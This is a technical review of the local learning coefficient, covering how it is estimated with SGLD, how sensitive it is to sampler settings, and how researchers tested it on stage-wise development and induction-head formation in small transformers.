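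The loss can also depend on a product of weights. For example, $w_1^2 w_2^2$ is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss region is a thin cross along the axes. Within the square from $-1$ to $1$, its area is $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon)$, which gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, whereas a regular model with two weights would have $\lambda = 1$.

When $m = 1$, halving a small $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify weights that are good enough. This is the sense in which papers call a low-LLC solution simple. The simplicity is relative to how the model is built, as Lau and colleagues show with a one-weight model,

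$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the lookup table is the right answer, the error near $w = 0$ is proportional to $w^8$ and the squared error to $w^{16}$, so the LLC is 1/16. If the identity is the right answer, the squared error near $w = 1$ is quadratic and the LLC is 1/2. This model finds the lookup table simpler to implement. A fall in the LLC therefore doesn't have to mean that the model has learned a neater algorithm.

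### Why curvature is not enough

Older measures of flatness use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and its trace is the sum of those eigenvalues. For a model with one weight, the Hessian is a single number.

| Loss near $w = 0$ | Hessian | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | 1/2 |
| $100\,w^2$ | 200 | 1/2 |
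| $w^4$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| constant (unused weight) | 0 | 0 |

The Hessian distinguishes the first two losses, even though they have the same LLC, but not the last two, whose LLCs differ. A common flatness measure, the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, is undefined if any direction has zero curvature, and neural networks have many such directions.

The LLC also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. Such a change stretches volumes by a bounded factor, which alters $c$ but not the exponent. In a network with ReLU units, for example, dividing one layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the next layer's by 10 changes the curvature but not the predictions. Lau and colleagues varied the rescaling factor over eight orders of magnitude, and their LLC estimate held steady. But they had to adjust the sampler by hand to match each rescaling, which is impossible when the rescaling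 is unknown.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the curvature of the Hessian on a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learns linear regression from examples in its context. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue showed only one of the four stage boundaries in the LLC curve. Since the LLC defined those boundaries, this comparison can't show which measure is the better detector. But the two do differ in practice, because for part of training the estimated LLC rose while the curvature fell.

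### The free energy argument

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learners. Instead of settling on one set of weights, a Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible set and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After $n$ samples, the probability of a region $W$ of weights is proportional to $e^{-F_n(W)}$, where

$$F_n(W) = -\log \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

is the region's free energy. Here $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ samples and $\varphi$ is the prior, the learner's initial distribution over weights. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Under certain technical conditions, for a region around a local minimum $w^*$,

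$$F_n(W) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

where the last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. The first term penalizes loss and the second penalizes a high LLC. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, loss counts for more as data accumulate.

If solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler solution A but an LLC 10 higher, then, ignoring smaller terms, the learner prefers A as long as $0.01\,n < 10 \log n$, which holds up to about 9,100 samples. Near that point, the odds shift towards B by a factor of $e$ roughly every 110 samples, so the learner goes from favouring A by a hundred to one to favouring B by a hundred to one within about a thousand samples. A smooth increase in data therefore produces an abrupt change of solution, in which the loss falls and the LLC rises. If two solutions have equal loss, the learner prefers the one with the lower LLC.

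Training by gradient descent may behave in the same way, but this is a hypothesis. Wang and Murfet (2026) explicitly call it one in *Patterning*, though they cite some theoretical and empirical support. Gradient descent keeps a single set of weights and moves it in small steps, so it cannot jump to a distant solution merely because that solution has become more probable. The number of training steps is also a different quantity from the number of samples in the formula.

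The argument doesn't fully describe what happens in transformers either. Hoogland and colleagues found stages of training in which the LLC fell, whereas it rises in the standard transition. They point out that a lower LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they have no full theory of when that should happen. The free energy formula gives a reason to try the LLC as a detector, but whether it works on transformers has to be tested by experiment.

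### From the definition to an estimate

Nobody can measure $V(\epsilon)$ directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises when the weights wander near $w^*$. Their estimator is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over weights drawn from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

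The first term in the exponent favours low loss, and $\beta$ controls how strongly. The second keeps the samples close to the checkpoint, and $\gamma$ controls how closely.

A short calculation shows why this recovers the exponent. Leave out the $\gamma$ term and suppose the volume is exactly $c\,\epsilon^\lambda$. The amount of volume at excess loss $\epsilon$ is then proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$, and the sampler weights it by $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. The average excess loss is

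$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda}\, e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda-1}\, e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\,d\epsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}$$

and multiplying by $n\beta$ leaves $\lambda$.

The standard choice is $\beta = 1/\log n$. With this choice, the average of $nL_n(w)$ matches the two leading terms of the free energy, and the estimator is asymptotically unbiased if the samples come from a suitable closed neighbourhood of $w^*$. The Gaussian term that pulls samples towards $w^*$ only approximates this restriction. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the approximation gives the right coefficient under some conditions on $\gamma$, but they have not proved this or identified the conditions.

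They draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. The procedure for one checkpoint is as follows.

1. Start a copy of the model at the checkpoint's weights $w^*$.
2. Draw a batch of $m$ training texts and compute the loss $L_m(w)$ and its gradient at the current weights.
3. Change the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big) + \xi$$

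where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise with variance $\eta$ in every weight. The gradient pulls the weights downhill, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically hundreds to tens of thousands of times, recording the batch loss each time.
5. Discard the early part of this chain, before the losses level off.
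6. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

Using batches saves a lot of computation but loses the theoretical guarantee of an unbiased estimate. To measure the effect, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. On a network with fewer than a thousand weights, the two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples, so batch noise had little effect there. The agreement doesn't establish that either estimate was right, because the test had no known value to compare them with.

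### How the settings change the reading

The loss $w^2$ at $w^* = 0$ is simple enough to solve exactly. The sampling distribution is

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\big(n\beta + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\big)\,w^2\Big)$$

which is a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta+\gamma)$. The average loss equals that variance, so

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta}{2n\beta + \gamma}$$

For the same loss landscape, the estimate is 1/2, the true LLC, with no localisation ($\gamma = 0$) and 1/3 with $\gamma = n\beta$. It approaches zero as $\gamma$ grows further.

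A more serious problem is that localisation makes the estimate depend on curvature. Replacing $w^2$ with $a w^2$ leaves the true LLC at 1/2 but changes the estimate to $a\,n\beta/(2a\,n\beta + \gamma)$. With $\gamma = n\beta$, this is 0.33 for $a = 1$ and 0.48 for $a = 10$. If training made a direction steeper without changing its degeneracy, the estimated LLC would rise, and a tester could mistake this for a change of structure. Localisation also affects degenerate directions at smaller values of $\gamma$. For $w^4$, it starts to matter once $\gamma$ is comparable to $\sqrt{n\beta}$, which is far smaller than $n\beta$ when $n$ is large.

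The value of $n\beta$ sets the scale at which the sampler explores the loss landscape, because the typical excess loss of the samples is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. For example, the loss $w^4 + 0.01w^2$ has a true LLC of 1/2 at zero, because the quadratic term dominates very close to that point. With $\gamma = 0$ and $n\beta = 100$, however, most samples lie where $w^4$ dominates, and the estimate is about 0.27. The estimate approaches 1/2 only at much larger values of $n\beta$, reaching 0.49 at one million. An estimate from a real model likewise describes its landscape at one scale, so comparing estimates made with different $n\beta$ mixes differences in scale with differences in structure.

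According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most in practice. For the loss $w^2$, with $k = 2n\beta + \gamma$ and exact gradients, the chain's variance settles at

$$\frac{1}{k\,(1 - \eta k/4)}$$

instead of $1/k$. At $\eta k = 1$ the estimate is a third too high, and at $\eta k = 4$ the chain diverges. Very small steps cause the opposite error. At $\eta k = 0.01$, the variance has reached only about 63% of its final value after 100 steps, so a short chain underestimates the LLC. In a model with many weights, the steepest direction limits the step size, while the flattest directions, which distinguish one degenerate solution from another, take the longest to explore.

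Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the recorded loss is truly flat, since even a slow upward drift can mean a large underestimate. They also calculate how often an error-correcting sampler would have accepted the same steps, and aim for 90–95%. A lower rate means that the steps are too large. (Their instructions for adjusting the step size have the two directions swapped.)

They suggest values of $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases, but used 100 for their own language model, with $\beta = 1/\log 100$. If $n$ was 100, as this $\beta$ implies, then $n\beta$ was only about 22, and localisation strongly influenced the result. The estimates were very similar across ten training runs, but a strong pull towards the checkpoint would produce consistent estimates whether or not they were close to the true LLC.

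### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training is not at a local minimum, because the optimizer can still reach lower loss nearby, and so can the sampler.

With the loss $w^2$, suppose the checkpoint is at $w^* = b$ instead of at zero. Without localisation, the samples still gather around zero, and the estimate is

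$$\hat\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2} - n\beta\, b^2$$

If $n\beta = 100$ and $b = 0.1$, the checkpoint's loss is only 0.01 above the minimum, but the estimate is $-0.5$, which is clearly wrong because a volume exponent can't be negative. The error is harder to notice at $b = 0.05$, where the estimate is 0.25, the correct value for $w^4$.

Increasing $\gamma$ keeps the sampler from running downhill. But once the pull is strong enough to determine the spread of the samples by itself, the estimate is approximately

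$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{\gamma}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr} H - n\beta\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the checkpoint. The result is then a measure of curvature minus a correction for the slope. Strong localisation therefore makes mid-training estimates stable partly by turning them into the kind of measure that the LLC was meant to improve on. The estimates for the linear-regression transformer were probably not at this extreme, because they sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the curvature.

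Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training once $\gamma$ was large enough, but they acknowledge that no theory explains why the estimates should be meaningful. They speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other landscape, one in which the current weights really are at a critical point. The theory also assumes independent samples, whereas a language model's loss averages over many overlapping portions of the same text. When they used a loss that meets this assumption, the estimates were nearly identical and in the same order, except at the final checkpoint, where the ordinary loss gave a higher value.

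Sampler settings must stay fixed over a training run for the estimates to be comparable, but no single setting suits every checkpoint. When Lau and colleagues tracked an image classifier through training, they tuned the settings once per set of experiments and removed the occasional negative or divergent estimates by hand. They report that this didn't change the shape of the curves. In a search for transitions, however, the removed checkpoints could be the important ones, since a sudden change in the loss landscape is a likely cause of a failed sampling chain. Anyone testing the method should report which checkpoints failed.

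### Tests against known values

The true LLC is unknown for most networks. The main exception is deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. They can compute only what a single matrix could, but their loss landscape is still degenerate because many combinations of matrices have the same product. For example, with two layers, one weight per layer and a target of 1, the loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Every point on the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$ is a minimum, and the LLC is 1/2 although there are two weights.

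Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on hundreds of random networks of this kind, with about a thousand to 100 million weights. The estimates closely followed the values from a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024, both when the researchers started from an exact solution and when they first trained the network for 50,000 steps. The test on trained networks is a useful check, but it gives little evidence about checkpoints from the middle of training.

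The formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, but the test used randomly chosen solutions, whose LLC could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the earlier test therefore compared the estimates with a lower bound. They built a benchmark where the exact LLC is known at each point. It includes the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to about 100 million weights and more typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

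In a comparison of five samplers, each had an average error close to zero on the most degenerate solutions at some step size. Plain SGLD reached that accuracy only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes: RMSPropSGLD, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to recent gradients, and AdamSGLD, which also averages the gradients over time. RMSPropSGLD's failures are also easier to detect. When its steps are too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above $d/2$, the largest value an LLC can take, whereas AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious warning.

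A search for transitions depends more on the order of the estimates than on their exact values. The same two variants were better at ranking networks by LLC, and they ranked well even at step sizes too small to give accurate estimates. But the ranking test compared different networks, which in the 10-million-weight class had between 2 and 20 layers and widths from 500 to 2,000. Their true LLCs presumably differ far more than those of neighbouring checkpoints in one run, so good rankings there don't show that a small rise or dip in an LLC curve is real.

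Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical solutions but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD overestimated it at typical solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. Both errors exaggerate the difference in LLC between more and less degenerate solutions. If the same happens in transformers, the direction of a large change in the LLC curve is more trustworthy than its size. The best sampler also varied with network size, and two momentum-based samplers did best overall in the small networks.

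Deep linear networks are an easier case than transformers in one important respect. Their LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best solutions, whereas in general this is only an upper limit. For example, the loss $w^4$ has one such direction but an LLC of 1/4 rather than 1/2, and the benchmark contains no degeneracy of this kind. The localisation was also very weak, since with a million samples and $\gamma = 1$, $n\beta$ was about 72,000 times $\gamma$. These tests support the estimator at exact or nearly exact minima with little localisation, but researchers apply it under different conditions during language-model training.

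There is no mathematical guarantee that SGLD samples correctly here. Existing proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from some point. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, which violates this condition whenever there is more than one layer. Earlier work showed that a version of the sampler without batches diverges when gradients grow that fast. It is an open problem why short, localised chains still give good estimates.

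### The refined LLC

The LLC of a whole model is a single number, so it can indicate that something changed but not where. A refined LLC restricts the measurement to one component, such as an attention head, or to a chosen data distribution, or both. Write the weights as $w = (u, v)$, where $v$ belongs to the component and $u$ to the rest of the model, and let $L'$ be the loss on the chosen data. The refined LLC is the exponent $\lambda$ in

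$$\text{volume of } \big\{v \text{ near } v^* : L'(u^*, v) \le L'(u^*, v^*) + \epsilon\big\} \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\big(\log\tfrac1\epsilon\big)^{m-1}$$

The estimator is the same as before, except that the sampler varies only $v$ and computes the loss on the chosen data. Researchers call the coefficient weight-refined if it covers one component and data-refined if it uses a special dataset. For example, a tester could look for induction heads by estimating one curve per head on text with many repeated phrases.

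The refined LLCs of the components do not add up to the LLC of the whole model. For the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, freezing either weight leaves an ordinary quadratic loss in the other. Each weight therefore has a refined LLC of 1/2, but the LLC of the two together is also 1/2, because a frozen weight cannot compensate for a change in the other. For $w_1^2w_2^2$ at zero, the refined LLC of each weight is 0, because freezing the other at zero makes the loss constant. A head's refined LLC can therefore change because of what other heads have learned, even if its own weights stay the same.

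When the estimate uses a selected dataset, the model may again not be at a minimum. For example, a model trained on mixed text is usually not at a minimum of the loss on code alone, so a data-refined estimate for code can be negative even at the end of training.

No exact LLC values are known for attention heads in a trained transformer, so tests on them can only measure consistency. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the refined LLC of one head over the training of a four-layer attention-only model. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a range of step sizes. Plain SGLD did not, and it sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate values without warning. One curve took about 15 minutes to estimate on the hardware that had trained the model in about an hour. At that rate, curves for all 32 heads would take about eight times as long as the training.

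## The local learning coefficient tested on small language models

Researchers at Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop, and their collaborators tested the LLC on the induction transition in two papers. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC of a whole language model and used it to divide training into stages. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, then tracked a refined LLC for every attention head in the same model.

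The model has about 3 million weights and two layers, each with eight attention heads and no MLP. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because Olsson and colleagues had already found induction heads in it, so they knew the transition would occur. They trained the model on part of the Pile for 50,000 steps. Each step processed 100 texts of 1,024 tokens, so the run covered about 5.1 billion tokens. The vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many words take several tokens, such as "D", "urs" and "ley" for "Dursley".

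The researchers became more cautious as they revised the first paper. An earlier title used the word "drives" to link degeneracy and development. The current title is *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and in the abstract they describe the evidence as suggestive.

### From a curve to stage boundaries

In the free energy argument, a learner stays near one solution for a while and then moves quickly to another. Hoogland and colleagues therefore expect the LLC to level off briefly before and after each change of structure, and they place stage boundaries at these plateaus. Their procedure has four steps.

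1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint.
2. Draw a smooth curve through the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting curves to noisy points.
3. Compute the slope of the curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary where the slope is zero, or where its size reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

They use the logarithm because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. For training step $t$, the two slopes are related by

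$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t} = t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt}$$

The choice of scale does not change where the slope is exactly zero, but it matters for near-plateaus. On the logarithmic scale, a rise of 1 per 1,000 steps is a slope of 0.9 at step 900 and 17 at step 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance. The procedure needs no further judgement once these settings are fixed.

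It produced five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Matching change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | uses position, learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
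| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | none found |

The LLC changes direction at steps 6,500 and 8,500, so the slope of a smooth curve has to pass through zero near those steps. It rises both before and after steps 900 and 17,000, so whether there is a boundary at either step may depend on the tolerance. The boundary at step 17,000, which marks the end of the induction transition, is therefore less secure than the two before it.

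### The measurements behind each stage

After drawing the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in the model that coincided with them.

For LM1, they counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, then measured the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's predictions. It was lowest at around step 900, only 0.3 nats above the smallest possible value. At that point, the model was predicting almost as if it could read only the current token.

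For LM2, they set the vectors that encode each token's position to zero and measured the loss again. This made a negligible difference before step 900, but the losses with and without these vectors diverged afterwards. By step 6,400, one direction accounted for 94.2% of the variation among the vectors. They therefore lay almost along a line, which may make it easier for a head to attend to recent tokens.

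The model also learned common sequences of three and four tokens during LM2. The researchers found such sequences by splitting single tokens from the larger GPT-2 vocabulary into the model's own tokens. They compared the loss on the last piece with the average loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model improved more at finishing words like "L/in/ux" than it did in general.

For LM3 and LM4, they used random sequences to score each head's attention. The previous-token scores of two first-layer heads rose during both stages. The prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose during LM4, while the in-context learning score fell. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, the model also got better at completing "Dursley" after the name's first appearance, as Olsson and colleagues had found in their models.

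The boundary at step 900 has the best support, because the two-token statistics and the use of position both changed there. The match for LM2 is looser, because that stage lasts 5,600 steps and a model at this point in training would be learning common sequences wherever someone drew the boundaries.

### An induction circuit spread over three stages

The induction circuit does not correspond to a single stage. Besides the previous-token scores that rose throughout LM3 and LM4, some first-layer heads were already paying more attention to the preceding token in LM2. The weights began to change even earlier. To measure this, Hoogland and colleagues used a K-composition score from Elhage and colleagues,

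$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}$$

where $W_{OV}$ combines the matrices that fix what a first-layer head copies, $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices of a second-layer head, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high score means that the second head forms its keys from the directions that the first head writes to. The future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near step 900, thousands of steps before they showed induction on random sequences.

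The date assigned to the circuit's formation therefore depends heavily on the measurement. If composition in the weights counts as formation, the circuit formed between steps 900 and 17,000, and every boundary in the table falls inside that window or at its edge. If only induction counts, the window is LM4, and the LLC boundaries enclose it well. The narrower test is more informative, because few methods would fail the wider one.

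The fall in the LLC during LM3 is also hard to explain. Building part of a circuit should make more weights matter and raise the LLC, but the LLC fell by 1.57 while the previous-token heads were developing. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible, but leave the question open. They give a more specific possible explanation for their other model, the small transformer that learns linear regression, whose LLC fell by 12.3 in one stage and by 44.1 in the next. During these stages, many of the scaling weights in its normalisation layers shrank towards zero, so the weights they multiply had less effect on the output. They identified no comparable change in the language model.

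The fall in LM3 is small compared with the rise of 48.9 over the first two stages, and estimation noise could produce a change of this size. Repeated estimates on the regression transformer had a standard deviation of 4.2 on a curve that rises by about 170, and the same relative error here would be about 1.2. However, Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model five times, with different starting weights and batches, and found LM1 to LM4 every time. Noise alone is unlikely to produce the same dip in all five runs.

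LM5 takes up two thirds of training, and the loss falls almost as much as in LM4. But the LLC rises by only 1.77, and none of the researchers' measurements changed in a way that would explain the stage. In three of the five runs, the procedure divided this period into two further stages. The LLC estimates are noisy late in training, so Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the extra boundaries. They also expect the LLC of a whole model to reveal only large changes, so a long stage with no boundary inside it can still include important development.

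### One curve for each head

Wang and colleagues looked for this finer development in the same training run by estimating a refined LLC for each of the 16 heads at each checkpoint. They number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 is a head in the second layer.

To find out what each head does, the researchers replaced its output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss increased most. They sorted these tokens by the patterns they complete. By the end of training, the model had two previous-token heads, two induction heads, one head that attends to the current token and eleven "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common token sequence, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from". Some multigram heads specialise in closing brackets and quotation marks.

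The curves were similar at first and later separated by type. In the second layer, all four clustering algorithms tested grouped the two induction heads by themselves. Two heads chosen at random from eight would be this pair one time in 28. The first-layer heads separated less cleanly. With two clusters, the previous-token heads were grouped with the current-token head and with 0:0, a multigram head that attends mainly to spaces early in training.

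Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, because the usual quality scores work poorly with only eight curves per layer. This gave them some freedom to pick a number that produced groups matching the known types. They reduced this problem by training three more models and applying the original run's groupings to the new models' curves. The groupings mostly carried over, although the induction heads were in different positions and two of the runs had only one. The errors they describe are in the first layer, where, for example, the method misclassified a previous-token head as a current-token head in one run.

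This is good evidence that induction heads have a characteristic curve in this architecture. But clustering only groups heads that develop alike, so researchers still need another test to find out which group contains the induction heads.

At the end of training, the second-layer multigram heads with higher refined LLCs had memorised more multigrams. Induction heads and bracket-matching heads, which follow simpler rules, had lower values. In their 2025 version, Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the values for a transformer, but they expect the order of the heads to be right. The multigram counts give this some support because they come from ablations.

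### Two induction heads with different dates

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, ended training with nearly the same refined LLC on ordinary text. To separate them, Wang and colleagues estimated it again on computer code, where variable names and punctuation often repeat. Compared with ordinary text, the refined LLC on code was higher for the induction heads and lower for the multigram heads in the same layer. The increase was largest for 1:6, which suggested that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, because the tokens that depended most on 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters.

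On code, the curve for 1:7 also peaked several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. The researchers checked this difference with ablations:

1. They removed 1:7 at each checkpoint and recorded how the in-context learning score developed without it. The score fell when the curve for 1:6 peaked.
2. They removed 1:6 instead. The score then fell when the curve for 1:7 peaked.
3. They estimated one refined LLC for both heads together. Its peak came at the end of the fall in the intact model's score.

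This is the best dating result in either paper. LM4 lasts 8,500 steps, and the whole-model LLC does not show that two heads formed at different times within it. The check is also a different kind of measurement, because ablation changes a head's output while the LLC estimator changes its weights. However, Wang and colleagues had several datasets and several features of each curve to choose from. A stricter test would be to choose the peak on code in advance, then use it to date the heads in new runs.

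### A circuit found with refined LLCs

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to look for a structure that nobody had described in this model. They reasoned that a two-layer model might coordinate its layers to predict complicated multigrams, and that this could displace simpler multigrams it had learned earlier. A one-layer model can learn many simple multigrams but has only one attention layer, so it cannot do this. They therefore replaced the usual targets with a trained one-layer model's predictions and estimated each head's refined LLC using a loss that measures how well the two-layer model reproduces those predictions.

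During LM3, these values began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads and rise for heads in the second layer. The fall was unexpected because ablations showed that the first-layer heads were involved in multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were ceasing to handle simple multigrams and starting to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer. They call this the multigram circuit.

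Three other kinds of evidence support it. First-layer head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions" at step 8,500, but by the end of training, removing it mainly affected the prediction of closing brackets and similar patterns. Over the same period, the prediction of "ago" in phrases like "years ago" moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer one. K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers increased during LM4, while the first-layer multigram heads composed less with the induction heads.

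The most direct check was path patching, which measures how much one component depends on another. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, recorded what the bracket-matching head 1:5 then produced, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. On text with nested brackets, this increased the loss from about the point in training they had predicted. On text with brackets that were not nested, it increased the loss during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. This fits the proposal, because matching nested brackets requires more coordination.

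Here the refined LLC helped researchers find something they did not already know, which is closer to its intended use than detecting induction heads. But they started with a specific hypothesis and chose a dataset to test it, so they did not discover the circuit through the LLC alone. The evidence is strongest for one bracket-matching head in one run, and the broader claim about multigram heads relies more on composition scores.

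The multigram circuit makes the whole-model curve harder to interpret, because it develops during LM3 and LM4, alongside the induction circuit. In every run that Wang and colleagues trained, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2. The whole-model curve may therefore dip in LM3 because the multigram heads became simpler while the previous-token heads were forming. This is a guess, since refined LLCs do not add up to the whole-model LLC. If it is right, the boundary at step 6,500 partly marks a change in the multigram circuit. Multigrams also continued to move between layers until some time after step 8,500, which may account for some of the development in LM5.

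### Comparison with simpler measures

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with curvature only on the regression transformer. Wang and colleagues made the comparison on the language model. They estimated the trace of the Hessian from

$$\operatorname{tr} H = \mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top} H v\big]$$

where each entry of the random vector $v$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. This avoids computing the full Hessian and costs about as much as estimating the LLC.

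The trace appeared to show the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at step 6,500. It also kept rising after LM4, when the LLC had nearly levelled off. The prefix-matching scores start to rise at the step 8,500 boundary, so the older measure also detects the start of induction-head formation. The extra boundary that the LLC provides comes before LM3, the stage hardest to explain.

The researchers consider the agreement between the two measures informative. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC estimator uses first derivatives at many nearby points, so the same numerical error is unlikely to affect both. But the researchers localise the LLC estimate strongly, with $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$, which makes it depend on curvature too. At these values, a quadratic direction with a curvature far below 7 contributes to the estimate nearly in proportion to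 its curvature, as it does to the trace. For much larger curvatures, the contribution to the estimate levels off at 1/2, whereas the contribution to the trace keeps growing. This difference alone could make the trace rise while the LLC estimate levels off. A direction in which the loss grows as $w^4$ would contribute only about 0.002 to the estimate, although its true contribution is 1/4. At these settings, the estimator can therefore detect little of the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from the Hessian in theory.

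The refined LLC has a clearer advantage for individual heads because it grouped heads 1:6 and 1:7 together. The Hessian trace for 1:7 peaked later than the traces of the other second-layer heads, but the trace for 1:6 could have belonged to a multigram head. Ablation also distinguished 1:7 clearly, but 1:6 less clearly. Ablation did better than the refined LLC on head 0:0, whose unusual early behaviour was more visible in how ablating it affected the loss. Ablation also usually takes less computation.

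Wang and colleagues also tried two other measures. The trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian, gave a similar but noisier curve. The approximate rank of the Hessian is the number of curvatures above a threshold. It did not show the stages clearly, and the shape of its curve depended on how they set the threshold, so they consider this result inconclusive.

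### The five criteria

| Criterion | Whole-model LLC | Refined LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the event | yes, though one boundary pair is unstable | yes |
| Dates it | encloses the rise of induction heads | separates the dates of two heads |
| Names the heads | cannot | groups them, but other tests must label the groups |
| Stays silent without it | not established | not established |
| Works without tuning on the answer | not established | partly, since the groupings carried over to new runs |

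The date is more impressive because the transition came late. For this batch and context size, the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to much larger models predicts an onset near step 1,400. The prefix-matching scores rose only after step 8,500, about six times as late, so a method that merely reproduced the expected date would have missed the transition. Even so, the run has four boundaries, any of which could match a known event, so some agreement would arise by chance.

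The boundaries also depend on the settings. When Wang and colleagues estimated the whole-model LLC on other datasets, the fall from step 6,500 to 8,500 shifted to about 5,500 to 8,000 on some datasets. On others, including simple children's stories and computer code, it flattened out. They suspect the main cause was an increase in $n\beta$ from 23 to 30. If so, a modest change in one setting can shift a boundary by 1,000 steps or remove the dip that defines LM3.

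The two papers also differ on how reliably LM3 occurs. Hoogland and colleagues found it in all five of their runs, whereas Wang and colleagues report that some of theirs had no stage in which the whole-model LLC fell. Those runs all still formed at least one previous-token head and one induction head, so the circuit can form without the dip. A tester who relied on the dip to detect previous-token heads would miss them in such a run.

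The closest thing to a control for the fourth criterion is a one-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues trained. At step 900, as in the two-layer model, it came closest to the two-token statistics, began using position and improved on common sequences. This suggests that the LLC boundary at that step marks a change that does not depend on a second layer. But step 900 was the second boundary in the one-layer model, whose LLC had fallen between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in the loss. The researchers did not investigate this fall, though they note that it resembles LM3.

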